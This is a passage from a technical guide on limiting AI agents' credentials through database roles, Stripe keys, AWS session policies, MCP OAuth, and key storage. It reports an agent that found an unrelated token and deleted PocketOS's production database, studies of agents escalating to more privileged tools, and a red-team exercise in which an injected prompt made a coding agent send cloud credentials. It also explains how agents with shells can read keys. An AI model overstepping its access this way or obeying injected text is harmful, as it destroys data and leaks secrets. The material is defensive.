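GRANT SELECT ON support.order_status TO support_agent;
```

The administrator then sets a password for the role and gives that password to the MCP server. The role can read four columns, but it can't read addresses or payment details or change anything in the table. It needs no permission on `orders` itself, because PostgreSQL by default checks the permissions of the view's owner instead. Every role can also run most of the database's functions by default, so the administrator should check that none of them lets the agent do something it shouldn't.

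This view still contains every customer's orders. The gateway rule for order lookups already blocks requests for a stranger's order, and the database can enforce the same limit with row-level security. An administrator attaches a condition to the table, and the database silently leaves out any row that doesn't meet it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE public.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_customer ON public.orders
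  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id =
         current_setting('app.customer_id')::integer);
```

For each ticket, the MCP server takes the customer's number from the ticketing system and stores it in `app.customer_id` before running the query. If the customer asks for someone else's order, the query returns no rows. If the server doesn't set the number, the query fails. Row-level security also hides all rows from any other ordinary role without its own policy, so the company has to write policies for its other programs before turning it on.

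But the two pieces of SQL don't work together as they stand. The view reads the table with its owner's permissions, and the owner of the view is probably the owner of the table too. According to PostgreSQL's manual, table owners normally bypass row-level security. The support agent would therefore see every customer's orders through the view, with no error to reveal the mistake. Since version 15, PostgreSQL has had a setting that applies the caller's permissions instead, as Tessl's *Row level security* notes:

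```sql
ALTER VIEW support.order_status
  SET (security_invoker = true);

GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, shipped_on)
  ON public.orders TO support_agent;
```

The role now needs permission to read those four columns in the table itself, but the policy applies whether the role reads them from the table or through the view.

These limits don't work if the MCP server logs in as an administrator, because PostgreSQL never applies row-level security to superusers or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. A table's owner can choose to be subject to the policies with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`, but a superuser can't. The exemption is useful for backups, which would be incomplete if they left out hidden rows. A developer who tests the policy from an administrator's account will also see every row, so the test has to use the agent's role.

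The policy also depends on who controls `app.customer_id`, because any role can change this setting for its own session. If the MCP server offered a tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, an injected instruction could get the model to change the customer number before running a query. The server should therefore run one fixed query and accept only an order number from the model.

### A payment key with a refund limit

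Suppose the company later lets the support agent issue refunds through Stripe, a payment service. The account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends giving an agent a restricted key instead. This key starts with no permissions, and its creator chooses none, read or write access for each type of resource. Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists at least one permission for every kind of API request. The support agent's key would need write access to refunds and read access to the payments behind them.

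These permissions cover whole types of object. A key that can refund $5 can also refund $5,000, and to any customer. Limits on amounts come from a separate feature, which Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes. If the company tags the key as belonging to an agent, Stripe by default holds every refund, payout and subscription cancellation the agent attempts until a designated person approves it. The company can then relax the rule for refunds so that approval is necessary only if

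- the refund is over $50, or
- the agent has already made 10 refunds that day.

The agent could then refund at most 10 × $50 = $500 a day without approval. The company has to join the two conditions with "or", because with "and" a $5,000 refund would go through if it was the first of the day. Both conditions have to be in the same rule because Stripe applies only one active rule to each kind of action.

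The agent can attach a reason to each approval request, but the reviewer shouldn't rely on it, because the text could have come from an injected instruction. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that explanations shown to a reviewer should come from facts the permission system holds, such as the task and the exact permission requested.

Stripe's *API keys* recommends an access policy for every live key, to limit where a stolen key can be used. If the company's server has a fixed internet address, the policy can accept requests from that address alone. Stripe blocks requests from any other address and notifies the company, which may be how the company learns of the theft. A company without a fixed address can allow its cloud provider's whole network, but then a thief who rents a server there could use the key too.

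### A cloud role narrowed for each call

Cloud providers can cut permissions down at the moment a program uses them. On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily. Suppose the documentation server keeps copies of suppliers' manuals in cloud storage. Its role can read, add and delete files, because the server replaces old copies every week. To answer a question from the agent, it only needs to read one. When the server asks AWS for temporary credentials, it can attach a session policy like this:

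```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::supplier-manuals/*"
  }]
}
```

The temporary credentials then permit only what both the role and the session policy allow:

P(session) = P(role) ∩ P(policy)

The role permits deletion but the session policy doesn't, so the server can't delete manuals while it answers the agent. If someone mistakenly added the customer database to the session policy, the server still couldn't reach it, because the role has no access to it. A mistake in a session policy can leave the credentials with more of the role's permissions than the tool needs, but never with permissions the role lacks.

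AWS recommends a session policy for each tool call, which avoids creating a separate role for every tool. But this requires control over the code of the agent or the MCP server. A company that uses a ready-made coding assistant with a ready-made server can't insert session policies, so it has to choose a narrow role in advance. An agent with a shell could also bypass the session policy if it found the full role's credentials on the machine.

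### What a short lifetime changes

The temporary credentials also expire. AWS's *AssumeRole* sessions can last from 15 minutes up to a maximum the company sets for each role, between 1 and 12 hours. Programs registered as a "GitHub App" can similarly obtain tokens that last one hour and are limited to named repositories and permissions. A static key works until someone revokes it, so how long a leaked key stays usable depends on how quickly the company notices the leak.

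A thief who steals a one-hour token can use it for at most one hour. If a static key leaks and the company notices after 90 days, the thief has had 90 × 24 = 2,160 hours. The one-hour token therefore cuts the thief's time by a factor of at least 2,160. If leaks happen at random points in the token's life, the thief has half an hour on average, which is a reduction of about twice that factor.

The harm may not fall by nearly as much. Suppose the order database holds 20,000 orders and each request returns one of them. At 10 requests a second, a thief could copy all the orders in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. A limit on the number of requests makes the short lifetime far more useful:

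| | One-hour credential | Static key, noticed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to a thief | 1 hour | 2,160 hours |
| Orders copied at 10 a second | All 20,000 | All 20,000 |
| Orders copied at 60 an hour | 60 | All 20,000, after about 14 days |

The service that accepts the credential has to enforce the limit, because a thief who contacts the service directly would bypass any limit in the company's gateway.

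Expiry doesn't prevent misuse by the agent itself, which gets a new credential whenever the old one runs out. It also doesn't recover data that was already copied, and if the credential could create other keys, those may still work after it expires. The secret a company uses to obtain new tokens, such as a GitHub App's private key, is usually long-lived, so a thief who steals it can issue new tokens for months.

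Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which more powerful permissions expire sooner. An agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. They acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, so they would either forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each use. Revoking a credential early doesn't take effect instantly, because services may keep a copy of the old token's permissions and finish requests already under way.

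Short-lived credentials are worthwhile for a small team when the provider issues them automatically. Replacing a static key by hand every hour is impractical, and doing it every month is easy to forget. GitHub's personal tokens can last up to 366 days or never expire. A 30-day token that leaks on its first day still gives a thief about a month of access, but it then stops working even if nobody notices the leak.

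### One key for each agent and each server

Suppose the company adds a second agent that drafts invoices, and gives it the support agent's database password because both need to read orders. One night the database log shows 5,000 lookups by `support_agent`, and the company can't tell from the log which agent made them. Changing the password to stop the lookups would stop both agents. Creating a second role would have taken a few lines of SQL and let the company disable one agent while the other kept running.

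Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and access only to the specific data it needs. Stripe similarly recommends a separate restricted key for each service. A key shared by two programs has to permit everything that either of them does, so each program gets permissions that only the other needs.

The servers used by a single agent should also have separate keys. If the issue-filing server and the documentation server shared one cloud key, a bad update to either could use the permissions of both. The nightly run on recorded tickets should have its own keys too, so the company can tell test traffic from real traffic.

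An employee's personal key is a poor choice for an agent. AWS reports that developers often share their own administrator credentials with agents, which companies made broad because they trusted a person's judgement. On GitHub, an issue an agent files with an employee's token appears under that employee's name, and the token stops working if the employee loses access to the repository. GitHub advises using a GitHub App for anything long-lived.

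Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, takes the opposite approach. It runs every call to its hosted MCP servers with the permissions of a named, signed-in person and doesn't allow service accounts. This makes someone accountable for each action and prevents the agent from exceeding that person's access. The approach suits an assistant that works for one employee at a time, but the support agent needs its own identity because it works through the night for customers who have no account in the company's systems.

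A separate key shows which agent made a call but not why. To connect a call to a ticket, the server has to record the ticket number with the call. On AWS, a server can attach tags to each temporary session, and the tags then appear in the activity log. The server writes those tags, so they are only as reliable as the server.

Separate keys also make replacement less disruptive, because each key is used in only one place. When someone replaces a key, Stripe can keep the old one working for up to seven days, which is useful for planned changes. After a leak, the company should expire the old key immediately, because a thief could keep using it during the overlap.

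### When a service offers only broad keys

Some services issue one key that can do everything. The company can then put its own small server in front of the service and offer the agent a single fixed operation. Suppose a delivery company's only key can track, redirect and cancel parcels, and the support agent needs to track them. The core of the server could be this short:

```python
def parcel_status(tracking_number):
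    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z0-9]{12}", tracking_number):
        return {"error": "invalid tracking number"}
    parcel = carrier.get("/parcels/" + tracking_number)
    return {"status": parcel["status"],
            "due": parcel["due"]}
```

Here `carrier` is the connection that adds the key to each request. The model supplies only a tracking number, and the code fixes the kind of request and the rest of the address, so the model cannot request a cancellation. The first line checks the number because an unchecked value could change the address and turn the request into a different one. A general tool that accepted any address would give the agent the key's full access.

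The last lines return two fields and drop the rest, such as the recipient's address. Sharma and Grossman show why leftover details matter, using the example of an agent allowed to read only this week's calendar. If an event is marked "weekly", the agent can infer that it will also happen next week.

AC4A can limit access across a whole service that itself offers only all-or-nothing access. For example, it can let an agent create calendar events without letting it change existing ones. Someone has to map every call to the resources it touches. That is worthwhile for a calendar with many operations, but for tracking parcels, a few lines of code are simpler to write and review.

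Some providers offer such wrappers themselves. Salesforce lets an administrator define one specific query and offer it to agents as a tool. It also has a separate server with read-only tools.

A wrapper limits what the agent can request, but the key behind it keeps all its permissions. Anyone who takes over the wrapper or reads its settings can cancel parcels, so it should run where the agent's other tools can't reach its files. The wrapper's check also accepts any valid number, so the agent can still track the wrong parcel.

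### What a key that is too narrow costs

An API key that is too narrow can break the tool that uses it. The billing company Lago lists seven Stripe permissions its software needs, six write and one read, and warns that a key without one of the write permissions "will silently break payment collection". A customer who granted only read access as a precaution might not notice the problem until payments stopped arriving.

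An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something more powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice between tools with different levels of privilege, where the weaker tool was enough for the task. It found that agents often chose the stronger tool anyway, and did so more after a temporary failure. According to Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 agents tested chose the stronger tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios.

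Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that this information cut the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, it mainly delayed the switch to a more privileged tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. A narrow key is therefore little use if the agent also has a tool with a broad key. If the issue-filing tool fails, for example, the agent should not have an administrator's tool to fall back on.

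People react to refusals in much the same way. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in access to get on with their work, and AWS describes developers who add permissions as an agent gains tools but never remove the old ones. Such habits have led to excess access in other systems. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Neither analysis was about agents, but the same teams will set up the agents' keys.

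The company can avoid much of this by finding the right permissions before the agent goes live. Stripe suggests running the application in a test environment and reading the log of refused requests. Each error message includes the missing permission, which someone can add before trying again. The company could do this with its 200 recorded tickets. The agent may have had no good reason to make some of the refused calls, so a person should decide whether each one was necessary.

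A sample of 200 tickets will also miss some rarely needed operations. If 1% of tickets require a particular operation, the chance that none of the 200 does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For an operation that 0.5% of tickets require, it is about 37%. The agent will therefore run into some unexpected refusals after launch, but the company doesn't have to widen the key each time. If one ticket in 200 needs an issue moved to another repository, an employee can move it in a minute, whereas a key with permission to do it would also have that permission on the other 199 tickets.

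## What does MCP's own authorization control, and what does it leave open?

A narrow key limits what a tool server can do at the service behind it, but a remote server must also control which clients can call it. MCP's rules for this build on OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The July 2026 revision is still current. In its November roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

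Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional and recommends the OAuth rules only for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server should instead take its credentials from its environment (the settings it receives when it starts). If the support agent's order server runs locally, the OAuth rules don't limit it, so the company has to rely on the database role and the gateway.

### From the first refusal to a token

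Suppose the issue-filing server runs remotely at `https://issues.example.com`. In OAuth, this is the "resource server", because it holds what the client needs to access. An "authorization server" signs people in and issues access tokens, the credentials the client sends with its requests. The company might run its own authorization server or use another company's. The messages below follow the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, with names changed to fit the support agent.

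The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401, names the scope the client needs and gives the address of a document with more details:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://issues.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="issues:read"
```

The client fetches that document, which lists the authorization servers that the MCP server trusts. It can also list the scopes that the server supports:

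```json
{
  "resource": "https://issues.example.com",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.example.com"],
  "scopes_supported": ["issues:read", "issues:write", "repos:admin"]
}
```

A similar document from the authorization server gives the addresses of its sign-in page and its token service. The client also needs a client ID, which the authorization server uses to identify it. The company can register its client in advance, or the client can use the web address of a public file that describes it. Many clients have registered themselves automatically, but the July revision deprecated that method.

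The client now opens the sign-in page in a browser. The address includes the scope and a `resource` parameter, which names the MCP server that the token is for:

```
&scope=issues%3Aread
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fissues.example.com
```

An employee signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code, and the client exchanges this code for an access token, repeating the `resource` parameter. It then sends the token with every request:

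```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: issues.example.com
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
```

The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. If either check fails, the client gets another 401. If both succeed, the agent can search issues. When it tries to open one, the token's scope is too narrow, and the server replies with status 403:

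```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="issues:write",
  resource_metadata="https://issues.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  error_description="Opening an issue requires write permission"
```

The client can go back to the sign-in page and request the missing scope, which MCP calls "step-up authorization".

Two safeguards protect the temporary code. In the first, PKCE, the client generates a secret and sends only a hash of it to the sign-in page. The client sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code, so an attacker who intercepts only the code can't use it.

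The second safeguard is stricter in the July revision. An agent may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could try to trick the client into handing over a code that a legitimate server issued. The client must therefore record which authorization server it chose and check it against the `iss` (issuer) value returned with the code. According to Model Context Protocol, PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the client would send its secret to the attacker too. But authorization servers don't yet have to include `iss`. If a server neither sends `iss` nor advertises support for it, the client proceeds without the check.

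Model Context Protocol (2026) lists six authorization changes in the July revision, including this one. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes them as established OAuth practice applied to agents, so a small company may find that an existing sign-in product already supports most of what MCP requires.

A harder problem for the support agent is that someone has to sign in through a browser, and nobody is there at night to do it. An employee could sign in once. If the authorization server then issues a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, the client can exchange it for new access tokens. A stolen refresh token can be as useful to an attacker as a stolen API key. The Model Context Protocol roadmap says that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The protocol's maintainers plan to standardise how agents identify themselves, including when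 they act for a user who isn't present.

### Why a token should work at only one server

This kind of access token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Every server the agent calls therefore receives a credential it could misuse.

Suppose the company's order server and documentation server trust the same authorization server, and both use a general scope called `tools:read`. The documentation server receives a valid token with every request. If an attacker took over that server, they could send those tokens to the order server. If the order server checked only the issuer, expiry date and scope, it would accept the tokens and return customers' orders.

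The `resource` parameter prevents this if every party handles it correctly. The client names the documentation server when it requests the token, and the authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience. The order server then rejects the token because it is meant for a different server. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this the step that provides most of the security, and says that audience confusion is the default when nobody sets an audience.

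MCP requires clients to send the `resource` parameter when they request a token, and servers to check the token's audience, meaning the server it was issued for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that this protection works only when the authorization server supports it. Some authorization servers may ignore the parameter and issue a token with no specific audience. The MCP server should then reject the token unless it can verify in another way that the token is meant for it. A company can test the audience check by sending a token issued for one of its servers to another, which should return a 401 error.

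A token's audience restriction doesn't stop a thief from using it at the server it was issued for. Short token lifetimes reduce that risk. The maintainers also plan to finalise DPoP, which requires the client to prove that it holds a private key as well as the token.

MCP also forbids a server from forwarding the client's token to the service behind it, such as a code host. If the code host accepts that token, the client can send it there directly and bypass every limit in the MCP server, including a short list of tools or a cap on requests. The code host shouldn't accept a token whose audience is the MCP server. Developers may still be tempted to forward the token, because the server then needs no credential of its own.

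Forwarding also makes incidents harder to investigate. The Model Context Protocol guidance warns that the code host's log may show the wrong source for requests, and that the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart. If the server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can also send stolen tokens through it. The server therefore has to get its own token or key for the code host.

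### A proxy that reuses a user's consent

A server with its own identity at another service can become a confused deputy. MCP's guidance describes how this happens when the server acts as a proxy for a service that also uses OAuth.

Suppose the issue-filing server has registered once with the code host, under the client ID `issue-proxy`, and uses that ID for all its users and their client programs. An employee, Ana, connects her usual client. The code host asks her whether to give `issue-proxy` access to her account. She agrees, and the code host stores a cookie in her browser to remember her answer.

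Later, an attacker registers a different client with the proxy and gets Ana to open a link that starts a sign-in for it. The proxy sends her browser to the code host under the same ID as before. The code host finds the cookie from when Ana approved the proxy and doesn't ask her again. The proxy then issues a code to the attacker's client without asking Ana about that client, which can use the code to reach the code host with her permissions.

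The code host can't distinguish between the client programs because they all reach it as `issue-proxy`. Three employees and two client programs make six user-client combinations, but the code host records at most three approvals, one for each user.

The repair is for the proxy to ask its own question before it sends anyone to the code host. Model Context Protocol sets out the sequence:

1. A client registers with the proxy and gets its own client ID.
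2. When a sign-in begins, the proxy looks up whether this user has approved this client.
3. If not, the proxy shows its own consent page. The page names the client, the permissions it would get at the code host and the address that will receive the code.
4. The proxy stores the answer for that user and client, and only then sends the browser to the code host.

The proxy must check that the receiving address exactly matches the one the client registered. It must also set the cookie that tracks the sign-in only after the user approves, because setting it earlier would let an attacker bypass the approval page.

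A consent page still protects users only if the client's name is genuine. A client can identify itself with a public file on its developer's website, but another program on Ana's computer could present the same file and receive the authorization code at a local address. The authorization server would then show her the name of a client she trusts. MCP recommends an extra warning when the receiving address is on the user's own machine, but this helps only if users understand it.

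The attack requires the proxy to accept new clients automatically, so a three-person company can avoid it more simply by registering its one or two clients by hand and turning automatic registration off.

### Clients that request every scope

The 401 response in the first example included the scope `issues:read`. Servers should include the required scope, but they don't have to. Without it, the client is supposed to request every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. For the issue-filing server, that means `issues:read`, `issues:write` and `repos:admin`, even if the agent only needs to search.

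Model Context Protocol's stated reason for having the client request every listed scope is that a general-purpose client doesn't know what each server's scopes mean, so the authorization server and the user can decide what to allow. The list is also supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, with the client requesting others later.

That works if the server's developer keeps the list short. The same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, because a stolen token then gives access to unrelated tools. The user isn't a dependable check either. An employee who wants the support agent to work will probably approve all three scopes, because the dialog doesn't explain which one the agent needs. The company can enforce a limit at the authorization server, which can grant fewer scopes than the client requests.

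### How permissions grow over three requests

A client that starts with one scope can still end up with all of them. When the server refuses a call and names a missing scope, the client adds it to the scopes it has already requested. If Cₙ is the set of scopes in the server's nth response, the client then requests

Qₙ = Qₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ

Suppose the issue-filing server also has a tool for moving an issue to another repository, and requires `repos:admin` for it. One unusual ticket leads the agent to try it:

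| Call | Scope the server names | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|
| Search issues | `issues:read` | `issues:read` |
| Open an issue | `issues:write` | `issues:read`, `issues:write` |
| Move an issue | `repos:admin` | `issues:read`, `issues:write`, `repos:admin` |

If the authorization server grants each request, the agent's next search uses a token that also permits everything under `repos:admin`. A union never removes a scope, and the specification has no instruction for clients to drop one they have finished using, so one ticket can widen the token for all later tickets.

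This rule replaced one that worked badly. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended that servers repeat the client's existing scopes whenever they asked for a new one. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server, built by the software company WunderGraph, that named only the missing scope. The test client, which used MCP's official TypeScript library, had permission to read employee records and needed permission to change one. The library requested the new scope in place of the old one, so the client lost its read permission. The next read brought back the old scope and removed the new one, and the browser kept opening for another sign-in.

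Soormally proposed that servers name only the scopes the current operation needs and that clients keep track of the rest. The July revision adopted this division. It stops the loop, and servers no longer need to track which scopes a client already has. But the client could have avoided the loop in other ways, such as by keeping separate tokens for reading and writing. That would limit what each call could do, but the client would have to manage more tokens.

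The new rule is also somewhat unclear about refused scopes. One passage tells clients to keep the scopes they were previously *granted*, and another tells them to keep those they previously *requested*. Under the second, a client would ask for `repos:admin` again at the next step-up even if an employee had just refused it, though the guidance recommends that clients remember recent refusals to avoid repeated prompts.

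Each increase in scope gives the authorization server and the user a chance to object, but an employee who sees a request for `issues:write` can't tell whether a real bug report or an injected instruction caused it. Dissanayaka describes step-up as a process designed for people clicking buttons and stretched to cover a program acting alone. OAuth records consent when the user grants access, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never imagined, and a valid token doesn't establish that the user would want any particular one.

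Both the client and the server software also have to support step-up. In *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, pcarleton reported that MCP's server libraries gave developers no easy way to declare which scopes a tool needs. In February 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the client offered no way to approve a new scope during a session, so the user had to log out and start again. When step-up is this awkward, people have a reason to request broad access at the start.

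The support agent doesn't need step-up authorization. Its work requires `issues:read` and `issues:write`, so the company can configure the client to request only those two scopes. The specification lets a client acting on its own behalf stop when it gets a 403. The agent can then pass the ticket to an employee, who can move the issue by hand.

### What the protocol leaves to the server's owner

In the formula for an agent's reach, R = T ∩ K ∩ N, the scopes on an MCP token can reduce only T, the actions available to that client. The server's own keys still determine K, and its network connections determine N.

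MCP defines how a server names a scope but not what the scope permits, so even the effect on T depends on the server's code. In WunderGraph's server, a configuration file lists each tool's scopes. A client needs one scope to connect, another to list the tools and a third to call any of them. Reading employee records also requires `employees:read`, and changing one also requires `employees:write`. A different server could put both tools under a single scope, or check no scopes after the client has connected.

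A server may use a call's arguments to decide which scope it requires, for example a different scope for each repository. But few scopes are likely to be as narrow as the support agent needs. A token with `orders:read` covers every customer's orders, and the agent uses the same token for all tickets, so the token doesn't identify which customer is asking. The company therefore still needs its gateway rule for order lookups.

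The same limitation affects servers that store information between calls. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so such a server now gives the client an identifier, such as the number of a draft return form, and the model includes it in later calls. MCP recommends tying each identifier to the authenticated user so that no other user can use it. But the authenticated user on every ticket is the support agent, so the server would accept an identifier that the model copied from one customer's ticket into another's. To prevent this, the company would have to tie each identifier to the customer as well.

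MCP's rules also don't limit the server's own credentials. The issue-filing server could check a token's scope and audience correctly and still contact the code host with an administrator's key. This matters more because MCP forbids the server to forward the client's token, so the server needs its own credential. The owner has to narrow that credential at the code host.

An access token does not restrict which internet addresses a server can contact. If a documentation server accepts tokens with the scope `docs:read`, the scope controls who may ask it to fetch a page. The server can still fetch pages from any site its network allows and send data to that site.

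The authorization flow adds outbound requests, because the client finds the sign-in page by following addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server could supply an address inside the company's private network. On a cloud machine, a request to such an address might expose the machine's credentials. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients require encrypted connections, refuse private addresses and apply the same checks to redirects. For clients that run on a server, as the support agent's do, it also suggests sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

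## Where should keys be kept so that the agent cannot read them?

An agent that can read a tool server's key and send web requests can bypass the server and every limit it places on the agent's tools. The only remaining limits are the key's permissions and any network restrictions.

### Where keys end up

Local MCP servers often get their keys from the client's configuration file. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) examined these files for Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code in *Threat Research*, a study for the identity company Okta. By default, any user of the machine could read them. Password-stealing malware already searches some of the folders involved, and backups may copy the files elsewhere. In some setups, the server could get its key only if the file stored it in plain text.

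Moving the key to an environment variable helps little if the agent has a shell, because programs normally pass their variables on to the programs they start. On Linux, a running program's variables also appear in a file that other programs run by the same user can usually read. Docker's `inspect` command can likewise display a container's variables.

The table assumes that the agent runs under the same user account as the person who set it up, without a sandbox:

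| Place | Agent with a file-reading tool | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Client configuration file | Can read it | Can read it |
| Environment variables | Sometimes, on Linux | Can read its own, and often other programs' |
| Project files, such as `.env` | Can read them | Can read them |
| Shell history | Can read it | Can read it |
| Tool output | Already in the model's context | Already in the model's context |
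| Saved transcripts on the machine | Can read them | Can read them |

The support agent has no file tool or shell, so it would see a key only if a tool returned one. But its three owners may well use coding agents on the computers where they keep its keys, and those agents can read files and run shell commands.

A sandbox doesn't necessarily hide the keys. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code, is off by default. When it is on, shell commands can still read most of the computer, including credential files, unless the user lists the files to block. The agent's file-reading tool follows its own permission rules, so blocking a file for shell commands doesn't block it for that tool. Local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

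Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a separate layer of protection for each way the agent could read keys. One removes credentials from the environment before the agent starts, another restricts what shell commands can read, and a third restricts the agent's own tools. OpenAI's Codex can also filter the environment variables its commands receive, and *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) gives a configuration that passes on only those on a short list.

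Such limits matter because models will often hand over a key when a request looks ordinary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have worked.

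### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database using a key unrelated to the agent's task. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a key, found a Railway token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.

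Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line program. It also permitted every other operation in Railway's interface, including deleting volumes, and Crane says nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available.

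Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway's guide to its API tokens lists separate types for accounts, workspaces and environments, but none that permits only changes to domains.

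Crane's first post also said, wrongly, that deleting the volume had also deleted every backup except one from three months earlier. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept copies elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. By then, rental companies had spent a Saturday without their recent bookings.

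Other reports get basic facts wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib calls Cursor Railway's editor, but Cursor is a company separate from both. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, so readers would miss the role of Railway's broad tokens.

Better storage and a narrower key would have prevented the deletion in different ways:

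| Change | Could the agent read the token? | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Full token stored out of the agent's reach | No | No |
| Token for staging only | Yes | No |
| Token for production only | Yes | Probably |
| Token for domain changes only | Yes | No, but Railway listed no such token |
| Full token behind a program that adds it to any Railway request | No | Yes |

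Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it would have been enough here, because the agent's task didn't require it. A staging token would also have prevented the loss, but Crane couldn't have used it if the domains belonged to production. The last row covers an agent that does need Railway for its work. Hiding the token from that agent wouldn't stop it from requesting a deletion.

Railway has since changed its interface so that every deletion takes effect after 48 hours, and users can undo it until then. This delay would have helped no matter which token the agent found.

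### Four ways to keep a key from the agent

The arrangements below are listed roughly from least to most protective. A company can combine them, and a careless version of a later one can be worse than a careful version of an earlier one.

| Arrangement | Where a long-lived key remains | How an agent with a shell might still get a key |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operating-system user | In a file that only the server's user can read | By gaining administrator rights |
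| Secret manager | In the manager, with a copy in the server's memory | By using the server's login to the manager |
| Short-lived credentials for a machine identity | Often nowhere on the machine | By requesting one from the same machine |
| Credential broker | In the broker or a store behind it | By breaking into the broker |

**A separate user.** The operating system can stop one user's programs from reading another's files. *Keeping secrets from Claude Code* recommends using accounts, groups and file permissions in this way. On Linux, an administrator could create a user for the order server and give it sole access to the file with the database password:

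```bash
sudo useradd --system orders-mcp
sudo chown orders-mcp /etc/orders-mcp.env
sudo chmod 600 /etc/orders-mcp.env
```

Setting a key file's permissions to 600 lets its owner read and write it and gives other ordinary users no access. The agent has to run as a different user that cannot run commands as an administrator.

A server that the client starts normally runs as the client's user, so the company has to start this one separately and have the client connect over HTTP. Other programs on the machine might then be able to connect too, so the server has to check who is calling. This setup costs nothing and takes perhaps an hour, which makes it a good first step for a team with one machine.

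A **secret manager** is a service that stores keys in encrypted form and releases them to programs that prove their identity. When the order server starts, it logs in to the manager, fetches the database password and keeps it in memory. The company no longer needs a copy in every configuration file, and it can replace the password in one place.

A tool server that fetches keys from a secret manager needs a credential to log in to it. If that credential is in a file the agent can read, the agent can fetch the keys too. The same is true if an employee has logged in to the manager's command-line program and the agent has a shell under that employee's account. A secret manager therefore protects a key from the agent only if the server and the agent run as different users or on different machines.

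Cloud providers can issue credentials to a machine or program based on its **machine identity** instead of a stored password, so there is no permanent key on the disk to copy. The company assigns a role to the virtual machine that runs the server. The server then requests temporary credentials from an address that only that machine can reach, and the provider issues them because it can identify the machine.

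Any other program on the machine, including an agent's shell, may be able to make the same request, so the role should belong to a machine or container that runs only the server. Claude Code's sandbox proxy blocks requests to hostnames that resolve to the usual cloud credential address, but only for commands run inside the sandbox.

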